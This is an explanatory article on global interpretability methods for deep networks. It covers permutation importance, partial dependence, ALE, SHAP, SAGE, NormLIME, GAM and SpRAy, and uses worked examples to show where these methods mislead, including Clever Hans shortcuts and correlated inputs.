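# Global interpretation methods for deep neural networks: how they work and where they fail

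## What does it mean to explain a whole network?

Global interpretation methods describe how a trained neural network behaves over all its inputs, or over a whole class of them. Most work in the wider field, known as explainable AI or interpretability, deals with single predictions. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies, that labelled a picture "wolf" solely because there was snow in the background. Global methods are appealing because anyone who knew about this reliance on snow could predict how the classifier would label new pictures. A good score on test photographs from the same places would not have revealed it.

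### What a network computes

A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. A lender might use one to score loan applications from input features such as income, existing debt and years in the present job. The network passes these features through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A network with three layers is a nested function, f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))).

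Layers consist of units, which many papers call neurons. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, write out the simplest case, a single unit fed directly by the inputs:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Training sets the weights w and the bias b. The function σ is nonlinear, for example the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one unit in the lender's network has a weight of 1.5 for debt, a weight of −1 for income and a bias of −0.5. For an applicant with a debt of 2 and an income of 1 on the lender's scale, z is 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the unit outputs σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

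That 0.82 is the unit's activation for this applicant. A layer of 500 units has 500 activations, which together form a vector, or a point in 500-dimensional space. Several methods depend on finding directions in that space that a person can interpret.

The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Researchers often explain the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of one class also depends on the logits of all the other classes.

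The gradient of a logit gives the rate at which the logit changes with each input feature or activation when the others are held fixed. In a linear model, y = w·x + b, the gradient is w for every input, so the coefficients are already a global explanation. Zhang and colleagues note that deep networks usually offer no such direct explanation. Their nonlinear steps make the gradient vary from one input to the next, which causes much of the difficulty of global explanation. For example, extra debt may count heavily against one loan applicant and hardly at all against another.

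Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for language models, describe printing all the weights as a global explanation at arguably the lowest possible level of abstraction. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 62 million parameters, and nobody could tell from reading them how it treats snow, for example. A useful explanation has to leave almost everything out, and the methods differ mainly in what they keep.

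### One decision, or all of them

If a lender's network refuses a loan applicant, a local explanation might be that her debts were high for her income. A global explanation might be that, over loan applications in general, the refusal score rises with debt, falls with years in the job, and barely changes with postcode. An applicant who wants to contest her refusal needs the local explanation, while a regulator who suspects discrimination needs the global one. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey that uses the same loan example, recommends global interpretability for finding out whether a model has a built-in bias or has learned some artifact in the data, a task it calls debugging.

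Neither answer follows from the other. The refusal may have depended on an unusual combination of circumstances that the general statement leaves out. And a thousand local explanations don't provide a general one until somebody decides how to combine them.

Guidotti and colleagues set a strict standard for global interpretability, which requires a person to understand the model's whole logic and be able to follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. Few, if any, methods for large networks seem to meet it, and in practice people accept one of several less complete kinds of explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe a gradual transition from local to global, with "semi-local" explanations that hold for a neighbourhood of similar inputs. Madsen and colleagues add explanations of one output class, such as which film genres affect whether a review is classified as positive.

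A global explanation can also describe subgroups of samples separately. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, objected that most global attributions (scores for how much each input feature matters) reduce a network's decisions to a single set of features. Their method, GAM, instead produces several sets and reports the share of the samples that each set explains best. In the lender's network, for example, a long time in one job might raise the scores of young applicants and lower those of older ones. The average effect could then be near zero, even though the network responds strongly to the feature in both groups.

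Even "all inputs" nearly always means a sample of them. Søgaard (2021) bases his definition on this in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, calling a method global if and only if some step in it fits parameters to a sample, which normally has to be representative. By this definition, learning a direction for "striped" from example pictures is global, but averaging a thousand local explanations is still local. Most other authors classify a method by what the resulting statement covers, so they would call the average global too. Their usage is more convenient for readers who want to know what an explanation covers, but Søgaard's definition draws attention to the sample. If the sample contains no self-employed applicants, the explanation doesn't show how the network treats them.

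Researchers long preferred local explanations, which account for single predictions. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) covered 50 papers, and 46 of them gave local explanations.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Explanations also differ in whether they describe which outputs follow which inputs or what happens in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on AI safety, distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic interpretability on this basis. Behavioural interpretability treats a network f as a black box and studies it through pairs (x, f(x)), with x drawn from a finite test set. Mechanistic interpretability examines the activations, and the parameters that produce them, to find out how the network arrives at its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds the causal aim of identifying the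 components whose activations are responsible for a given behaviour.

Two programs can produce the same outputs through different steps. Suppose one squares two numbers and subtracts the second square from the first, while the other multiplies the sum of the numbers by their difference. Their outputs always agree, since a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), but their intermediate values differ, so a description of the first program's steps is false of the second. With neural networks, agreement is also known only for the inputs that have been tested. A summary of a network's behaviour on a finite test set does not settle what it will do off-distribution, that is, on inputs unlike those it receives in training or in use.

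Researchers trying to explain a network's internals also need data on its behaviour, because without it they cannot sketch a plausible mechanism in the first place. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) accepts that success at an input–output task does not show how the network does it, but calls a strict split between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best. The labels have also shifted. Probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read a property off a layer's activations, is older than mechanistic interpretability, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that people now often class it as a mechanistic method.

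A global explanation can describe a network's behaviour or its mechanism. For example, a decision tree that imitates the lender's decisions describes behaviour over all applications, while a claim that a certain unit responds to high debt in any applicant describes part of the mechanism.

### After training, or by design

Most of the methods are post hoc, meaning they analyze a trained network without changing it. The alternative is to build a network that people can understand. Zhang and colleagues call the first approach passive and the second active. One active method they describe adds a term to the training objective that pushes each filter (a unit applied at every position of an image) either to respond to one consistent pattern, such as animal heads, or to stay inactive.

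Post hoc methods cannot make the network perform worse, and they can be used on a system already in operation, for instance in a legal dispute. Critics reply that these methods often give false explanations, and that we should not expect a model to be explainable if nobody designed it to be. Madsen and colleagues consider the criticism valid but point out that explainable designs depend heavily on the task and that industry rarely builds them.

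A readable design may also be only partly readable. One kind of question-answering network assembles a chain of modules with names like "find", "filter" and "find-max-num". A person can follow the chain but may still not understand how the network chose it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore hold readable designs to the same tests as post hoc methods. They write that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Their example is attention, the weights that many language models use to combine information from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it.

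### Convincing and true

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly warn against confusing an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it seems to people, with its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. They found that many papers did not distinguish them, and most did not specify which one they were evaluating.

To show how far the two can diverge, they invent a system that highlights the supposedly important words of a text. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn which answers to trust and make better decisions as a result. The explanations would do well in a user study, even though all of them are false, since the highlights were chosen at random and had no part in the model's answer. The case is extreme, but they observe that any correlation between how plausible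 the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was true of the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems right, and it applies with some force to global explanations, which tend to be short and to agree with what experts expect. Most zoologists would accept the explanation "The network recognises wolves by the muzzle and ears", but it would be false of the classifier that relied on snow. Plausible but false explanations are dangerous where the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

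Researchers often use two other qualities as proxies for faithfulness because they are easier to measure. One is *fidelity*, which applies when the explanation is itself a model, such as a tree or a set of rules. Fidelity is the degree to which this surrogate's outputs match the network's. A surrogate can match the network's outputs but compute them differently, as with the two arithmetic programs.

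*Stability* means that similar inputs with similar outputs receive similar explanations. For a global explanation, the natural counterpart is that a new sample of data or a second run of the method gives much the same result. Instability is a warning sign, but stability proves little, since a method that ignored the network and always gave the same explanation would be perfectly stable. The requirement also assumes, as Jacovi and Goldberg spell out, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. This does not always hold. Zhang and colleagues cite the finding that an imperceptible change to an image can alter a network's prediction arbitrarily, so small differences between inputs can greatly affect what happens inside the network.

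Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the network, so it will misdescribe what the network does on some inputs, and a critic can always find such an input. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to refute explanations this way. They would rather ask on which tasks, and in which regions of the input space, an explanation is faithful enough to use.

### The vocabularies of explanation

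Every explanation is stated in some vocabulary, and global methods fall into five families according to which one they use.

| Vocabulary | An example of a statement | Where the terms come from |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Debt matters most to the score, postcode hardly at all | Whoever designed the network's input |
| Rules | If debt exceeds 40% of income and the applicant has under two years in the job, the network refuses | Usually the input features, combined into conditions |
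| Named concepts | Stripes in a picture raise the score for "zebra" | A person, who collects examples of the concept |
| Single units | This unit responds to the heads of animals | The network's units, which a person or a program labels |
| Discovered concepts | This direction in a layer is active on pictures of snow and ice | An algorithm, with a name that someone adds afterwards |

Input features work well for explanation when each one is meaningful by itself, like the columns of a loan application. Researchers who work on images turned to concepts, such as "stripes", because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Madsen and colleagues observe that more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less well. For example, a person can test for "stripes" without knowing whether the network divides up images that way.

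Earlier surveys classified methods differently. Guidotti and colleagues sorted them by the problem they address, the form of the explanation, the type of data and the type of model. Zhang and colleagues used three dimensions: whether a method is passive or active, where it falls between local and global, and whether its explanations consist of examples, attribution, hidden semantics (the meaning of units and layers) or rules. In 2022, Saleem and colleagues published a survey in *Neurocomputing* that covered only global methods. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) reviewed more than 50 surveys to merge their terms.

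Søgaard reviewed ten such taxonomies and found every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Six methods appeared in more than one taxonomy, and four of those six had received conflicting classifications. He objected to Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy because "hidden semantics" refers to a part of the model, whereas "rules" and "examples" refer to forms of explanation, so a method can belong under both. Sorting by vocabulary does not fully avoid this problem, since some methods describe a single unit with a logical rule and could go in either family. The five families are a rough guide, and the exact boundaries between them matter little.

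They arrived in a rough historical order. In the 1990s, researchers extracted rules from networks. Towell and Shavlik's rules, for example, had the form "if M of these N conditions hold, then Q". According to a review by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), most rule-extraction methods developed over more than two decades suit only shallow networks. In the 2010s, deep image classifiers made attribution prominent, at first for the pixels of single pictures. Later that decade, Kim and colleagues introduced the test for named concepts used in the stripes and zebras example. In the 2020s, attention moved to large language models and to dictionaries of learned directions. Researchers obtain these dictionaries by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list. The entries start without names, and researchers name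 them by looking at what activates them.

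## Which inputs does a network rely on overall?

The most direct global explanations score each of a network's input features by importance, or plot how the network's output changes with each feature. But "importance" has several definitions, and they can give quite different scores for the same feature of the same network.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, and it computes their product, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. The output is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. Suppose also that the product is the right answer, so the network never makes an error. The network relies on both inputs, but neither input alone helps predict the output, because whatever the value of one input, the output is still equally likely to be +1 or −1.

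### Shuffling one column

Permutation importance is the rise in a network's error when the values of one feature are shuffled. To measure how much the lender's network relies on debt, an analyst records its average error on a table of past applications, shuffles the debt column so that applicants receive each other's debts, and measures the error again. Shuffling keeps the same debts in the column but removes their relationship to the applicants' other features and to who repaid. The analyst doesn't have to retrain the network or look inside it.

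Leo Breiman introduced the measure in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, apply it to any prediction model and define it through two expected losses. A loss L is a penalty for error, such as the squared difference between the output and the right answer y. If x₁′ is the value of x₁ from another sample, chosen at random, then

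importance of x₁ = E[L(f(x₁′, x₂), y)] − E[L(f(x₁, x₂), y)]

where E is the average over the data. A single shuffle gives a noisy estimate, so Fisher and colleagues combine each sample's x₁ with the remaining values of every other sample, which makes n(n − 1) combinations for n samples. Their main definition divides one loss by the other instead of subtracting, so that a score of 2 means the error doubles. The difference is the better choice for the example, where the original loss is zero and the ratio has no value.

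In the example, x₁′ equals the true x₁ half the time, and the output is still right. The other half of the time, the output's sign flips, so the network gives −1 instead of +1, or the reverse, for a squared error of 2² = 4. The average squared error is 2, so x₁ has a permutation importance of 2, and so does x₂.

A common alternative is to train a second network without the feature and compare the two errors. In the example, a network without x₁ does best by answering 0 every time, which gives a squared error of 1. This is half the permutation importance, because a network trained without x₁ learns to give this middle answer, while one that receives a wrong x₁ bases its answer on the wrong value. Fisher and colleagues object that the comparison involves two models and so doesn't measure how much either of them relies on the feature.

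Permutation importance describes a single network, but another network with the same accuracy may rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore also define *model class reliance*, the range of permutation importance over all models of a chosen class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. If even the lowest value in the range is high, all of these models rely heavily on the feature. They used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, whose workings they could not inspect. They analyzed models that predicted the COMPAS scores fairly well and concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relies on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS. They left computing the range for neural networks as an open problem.

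### Plotting the average output

A high importance for debt doesn't reveal whether more debt raises or lowers the refusal score. Jerome Friedman's partial dependence plots, also from 2001, are meant to show this. The analyst picks a level of debt, assigns it to every applicant in the data, leaves their other features alone and averages the network's outputs. Repeating this for a range of debts gives a curve:

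PD(x₁) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x₁, xᵢ₂)

where xᵢ₂ is the value of x₂ in sample i. With more than two features, xᵢ₂ stands for all the others together.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as a replacement, mainly because partial dependence is unreliable when inputs are correlated. ALE uses small changes to each applicant's own debt. The analyst first cuts the range of debts into intervals, usually with equal numbers of applicants in each. For every applicant in an interval, the analyst computes the output with debt at the interval's upper end, computes it again with debt at the lower end, and subtracts. The average of these differences is the local effect of debt in that interval. Adding up the local effects from the lowest interval to the one that contains x₁ gives the height of the curve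 at x₁:

ALE(x₁) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, xᵢ₂) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ₂)] − constant

Here zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the ends of interval k, the inner sum covers the nₖ samples in that interval, and the constant shifts the curve so that its mean is zero. ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence, because it runs the network twice per sample, whereas partial dependence runs it once per sample for every point on the curve. Apley calculates that partial dependence needs 25 times as many runs as ALE for a plot with 50 points, and 625 times as many for a plot of two features together.

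Both curves are flat at 0 in the example. The output is x₂ when x₁ is set to +1 in every sample and −x₂ when x₁ is set to −1, and both average 0. For ALE, moving x₁ from −1 to +1 changes the output by 2x₂, which is +2 in half the samples and −2 in the other half, so the average change is also 0. Apley gets the same flat curves for a product of two independent, normally distributed inputs. Anyone who looked only at these plots would conclude that the network ignores both inputs.

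One remedy is to draw a separate curve for each sample, known as an individual conditional expectation plot. In the example, half of these curves would rise from −1 to +1 and half would fall. Apley advises plotting features in pairs where they interact strongly. For the pair in the example, the partial dependence is x₁x₂ itself, so the plot shows the full relationship. But a network with 30 features has 435 pairs, and a product of three features would be flat in every pair's plot.

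A curve also doesn't give each feature a score, so it can't directly rank them. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), which Apley co-wrote, develops importance measures from ALE.

### Averaging Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it together. The players join one at a time, and each receives what the payoff gains when they join. Since the gain depends on who is already there, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For d players and a payoff v(S) for each group S, player i receives

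φᵢ = (1/d) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

where the sum covers every group S without player i, |S| is the size of the group, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. This is the only division that meets a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the total gain, and a player who never adds anything must receive nothing.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies this rule to a single prediction. The input features are the players, and v(S) is the network's average output when only the features in S are known. For the input (+1, +1), the example network outputs 1. With neither feature known, the average output is 0. Adding x₁ leaves it at 0, and then adding x₂ raises it to 1, so in this order x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. In the opposite order, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 0.5. For an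 input whose signs differ, the output is −1 and each feature gets −0.5.

These are local explanations, and the usual way to make them global is to average their sizes over m samples:

Iⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

where φᵢⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j for sample i. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5 for both features. If we keep the signs, the values of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel and the mean is 0. This isn't peculiar to the example. When the inputs are independent and the average covers the same data as the payoffs, the signed mean is zero for every feature of every network, because each v(S) then has the same mean, namely the network's mean output. It is useless as a summary of direction.

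Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that a feature can have a large mean absolute SHAP value and no overall direction. Their proof uses a model that adds a multiple of x₁² to a multiple of x₂. If x₁ is symmetric around zero, the output rises as x₁ moves away from zero on either side, so the best straight line through the outputs has no slope in x₁. They suggest reporting direction separately, in a table that lists the features with the highest SHAP importance alongside the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the network's outputs and a measure of how well it fits. For the product of x₁ and x₂, both coefficients would be 0, but the measure of fit would also be 0, which would at least warn the reader that the linear model captures nothing of how the output depends on the inputs.

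### Dividing up the accuracy

SHAP values add up to an output, whether or not the output is right. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, instead define importance by how much a feature helps the network to predict well. Their method, SAGE, keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the payoff with a reduction in loss over the whole dataset:

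v(S) = E[L(mean output, y)] − E[L(f_S(x_S), y)]

where f_S(x_S) is the network's average output given only the features in S. In the example the mean output is 0, which has a squared error of 1. With x₁ alone the average output is still 0, so the error stays at 1 and v({x₁}) = 0. With both features the error falls to 0 and the payoff is 1. Each feature's SAGE value is therefore the average of 0 and 1, which is 0.5, and the two values add up to the whole reduction in error.

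Covert and colleagues use the same payoff to compare older methods. Some of these remove one feature from the full set, and others measure how well a feature predicts by itself. In the example, removing x₁ lowers the payoff by 1, while x₁ alone does not raise it. Methods that remove one feature can fail when two features are exact copies, because removing either one does no harm and both appear unimportant. Methods that test each feature by itself can fail when two features are useful only in combination, as in the example, because neither appears to have any value. SAGE takes account of every subset of the features.

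The number of subsets doubles with each additional feature, so in practice SAGE uses randomly chosen subsets. The algorithm picks a sample and a random order of features, reveals the features one by one, and records how much the loss falls at each step. It replaces the features that are still hidden with values from other samples. It can stop when the uncertainty of the estimates is small, for instance 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Computing SHAP values for the loss on every sample and averaging them would give the same SAGE values, but Covert and colleagues found that this took 100 to 10,000 times as many runs of the model.

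They tested SAGE on five datasets, explaining a neural network on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and simpler kinds of models on the other four. For each dataset, they drew several thousand subsets of features, trained a new model on each, and measured how well the subsets' total importance correlated with the models' performance. Removing one pixel and retraining has almost no effect on a digit classifier, so importance scores computed that way were meaningless on MNIST, with a correlation of −0.45. SAGE hardly beat permutation importance, with correlations of 0.4868 against 0.4855 on MNIST and 0.9937 against 0.9918 on bank marketing data. On credit data, permutation importance was slightly ahead. Because this test uses retrained models, it measures which features are informative in the data more than how the original network used them.

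Their experiment on faulty data is a more persuasive use of SAGE. They took a model that predicted the success of a bank's phone marketing and fed it test data in which the month was off by one. The model's accuracy fell, and the SAGE value for the month was much lower than on clean data, which pointed to the corrupted column. SAGE values also revealed a change in the units of call duration in the same way.

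*xplainfi* (2026), a package for the statistics language R, includes SAGE among its importance measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against selecting features by their global Shapley scores, as analysts might do to train a smaller model on only the highest-scoring features. It cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the Shapley conditions do not guarantee a good subset.

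### Influence on the output, or on the error

Permutation importance and SAGE depend on the right answers, while the curves and SHAP depend only on the network's outputs. The difference is largest when a network is wrong. Suppose we keep the example network unchanged but set each right answer to +1 or −1 by coin toss. The network still computes x₁x₂, so it relies on its inputs exactly as before.

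| Measure for x₁ | Right answer is x₁x₂ | Right answer is random | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | The rise in error when x₁ takes values from other samples |
| Partial dependence, ALE | flat at 0 | flat at 0 | The change in average output as x₁ varies |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | The size of x₁'s share in single outputs |
| Mean signed SHAP | 0 | 0 | The average of those shares, with their signs |
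| SAGE | 0.5 | −0.5 | x₁'s share in the reduction of error |

Permutation importance falls to 0 because the network's squared error is 2 both before and after the shuffle. SAGE values become negative because always answering 0 would give an error of 1, while the network's use of its inputs raises the error to 2. SAGE attributes half of that increase to each feature.

This matters for the regulator who wants to know whether the lender's network uses postcode. Postcode could decide who is refused without making the predictions more accurate, and its permutation importance could then be close to zero. The regulator needs a measure based on outputs, such as mean absolute SHAP. Fisher and colleagues mention another such measure, from Datta and colleagues, which shuffles a feature and records how much the predictions change. An engineer looking for features that make the network worse would do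 better with SAGE.

### Combining explanations of single predictions

All these methods give a single set of scores or curves for the whole dataset, which Ibrahim and colleagues objected to. The problem is easy to see with images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) explains an image classifier's decisions with heatmaps that mark how much each pixel contributed. The important part was the wheelhouse for some ships and the sails or the bow for others. When the heatmaps were averaged, the most important region for "ship" was the centre of the image.

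One approach is to show people a few well-chosen local explanations. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains a prediction by generating inputs similar to the original, running the network on them, and fitting a linear model with only a few non-zero weights. Their SP-LIME method picks a small set of these explanations for a person to read. It scores each feature by its weights across all the explanations, then picks the set whose features have the greatest total importance, which favours explanations that don't repeat each other. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the reader still doesn't learn what proportion of the samples each explanation describes.

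Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2019), in *NormLime*, merge the linear models into one score per feature:

S(i) = average of |wᵢ| × |wᵢ| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The average covers only the explanations in which feature i has a non-zero weight. Suppose debt has a weight of 3 in an explanation whose absolute weights add up to 4. It contributes 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 to the average. In an explanation with a total of 12, the same weight contributes 0.75, because debt is a smaller part of that explanation. Since the average leaves out zeros, a feature that dominates one explanation in a thousand can score as high as a feature that dominates all of them, so the score doesn't show how often the network relies on a feature.

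NormLIME can also average over one class at a time, and Ahern and colleagues tested this version on people. They trained a network on MNIST that classified 99.04% of test images correctly, then used four methods to produce pictures of the pixels important for each digit. The 83 participants, all with graduate degrees, chose the picture that best highlighted what distinguishes a digit from the other nine. NormLIME received 939 of the 1,660 votes, LIME 438, and two gradient-based methods 151 and 132. The participants knew what the digits look like but could not check which pixels the network used, so their votes measure plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. Ahern and colleagues also retrained the network on selected pixels in numerical tests, and report that NormLIME identified the important ones more accurately than several other methods.

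Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), the method of Ibrahim and colleagues that describes subgroups separately, starts from local attributions made by LIME or a similar method. It drops the signs, rescales each attribution so that its scores add up to 1, and treats it as a ranking of the features. It then measures how far apart two rankings are, in one version by looking for pairs of features whose order differs:

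distance = Σ wᵢwⱼ, over pairs i, j in opposite order

where wᵢ is the product of feature i's scores in the two attributions. A clustering algorithm sorts the attributions into K groups and picks the most central member of each, called the medoid. GAM reports each medoid as a global explanation, along with the share of samples in its group.

These weights are meant to emphasize features that matter in both rankings, but they also make some of the sharpest disagreements look small. For two features, the attributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are 0.0081 apart, while (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which disagree far less, are 0.0576 apart.

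GAM worked on artificial data for which Ibrahim and colleagues knew which features mattered. They made a dataset with two features, A and B, where only A predicted the class in half the samples and only B in the other half. They trained a small network on it to 99% accuracy and applied GAM to 2,000 test samples. GAM divided these into a group of 953 with a score of 0.93 for A and a group of 1,047 with a score of 0.95 for B. A plain average would have given each feature about half the importance, which is wrong for nearly every sample. When A was the predictive feature in 75% of samples, GAM put 72% of samples in the group for A.

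They also trained a network to recognise poisonous mushrooms. The three groups had almost the same top features, led by odour, and the choice of local attribution method made little difference. Five of the six most important features in a separately trained set of decision trees also ranked near the top. This agreement is weaker evidence than the results on artificial data, because the trees show which features are useful for recognising poisonous mushrooms, and the network could have used others.

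### Clustering heatmaps

GAM needs features that mean something individually, so its authors did not intend it for pixels. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to find groups among heatmaps. They make the heatmaps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and passes it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its activation:

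Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and the sum over h covers every unit that feeds j. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 0.8, they receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the network's output.

SpRAy makes a heatmap for every image of interest, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, and clusters them by similarity. It uses spectral clustering, which computes the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities between heatmaps. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the heatmaps fall into well-separated groups. A person then looks at the groups and tries to work out what the classifier is doing in each.

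The best-known result comes from a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, which compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique for image recognition. Both were good at recognising horses. But heatmaps showed that the Fisher vector classifier often relied on the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised these horses. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its prediction changed from "car" to "horse". They called this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

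The Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, though people sometimes retell the story as one about a deep network. The deep network relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected it. Researchers originally discovered the problem by inspecting individual heatmaps, not by using SpRAy. SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse images into four groups. The classifier relied on the tag in two groups, on the horse and rider in another, and on hurdles and other surroundings in the fourth.

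SpRAy did find a new fault in the deep network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output. In both cases, the researchers used heatmaps to form hypotheses about what the classifier relied on, then tested them by changing the image.

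*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) made the groups easier to see in large datasets by using an intermediate result of the clustering to draw a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried SpRAy on a version of MNIST in which half the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps for zero formed two distinct clusters, one for classification by colour and one for classification by shape. However, the researchers had planted the colour themselves and knew what to look for.

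The number of clusters can differ from the number of strategies. The horse tag produced two clusters, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, probably because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position and the tag was in different places in the two formats. By the same logic, a classifier that relied on a tag placed anywhere in the image might produce no clear cluster.

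## When do overall importance scores mislead?

The network that multiplied x₁ by x₂ had independent inputs. In real data, inputs are usually correlated, as income and debt are, which makes the scores much harder to interpret.

### Two copies of one input

Suppose a target z is −1 or +1 with equal chance, and x₁ and x₂ are both exact copies of it. The network computes their average, f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and is always right. If an analyst shuffles x₁ across samples, its value stays correct in half of them and has the wrong sign in the other half. When the sign is wrong, the two inputs cancel and the network outputs 0, which gives a squared error of 1. The mean squared error therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, and this increase is the permutation importance of x₁.

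The entire increase comes from the pairs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), which never occur in the data. The network was not trained on such pairs, so its outputs for them are more or less accidental. Another network might output z for every real pair and 10 for every mixed one. It would make the same predictions on real data, but the permutation importance of x₁ would be 50.5.

Ordinary shuffling measures *marginal* importance, because it draws the new values from the feature's overall distribution. To measure *conditional* importance, the analyst draws them from the feature's distribution given the other features. In the example, this means shuffling x₁ only among samples with the same x₂. This changes nothing, so x₁ has a conditional importance of 0. The same is true of x₂, even though the network has no other inputs.

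### Pregnant men

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes men as likely as women to be marked pregnant, so some of the inputs to the model describe pregnant men.

Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation between inputs affects permutation importance, using simulated data with a known correct ranking. The target was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, and the first five inputs all had a weight of 1. When the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two inputs a correlation of 0.9. For the forest and the neural network, those two now ranked above the other three inputs of equal weight, and often above an input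 with a weight of 1.2. The linear model's ranking stayed correct, so correlation causes this error only in combination with a flexible model.

Shuffling a feature can overstate its importance when it is correlated with other features. One explanation is that shuffling forces the model to extrapolate. In one experiment, 100 neural networks were trained on data in which only one of two correlated inputs affected the target. Their outputs varied much more across networks in regions without data. Shuffling moves many samples into those regions, where the erratic outputs raise the error, and this increase is counted as importance. Partial dependence plots have the same problem because they also assign a feature's values without regard to the others.

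Hooker and Mentch recommend three alternatives:

- draw the feature's new values from its distribution given the other features, which requires a model of that distribution;
- drop or shuffle the feature and train a new model before measuring the error;
- fit an additive model, one that sums a separate curve for each feature, to the network's outputs and plot its curves.

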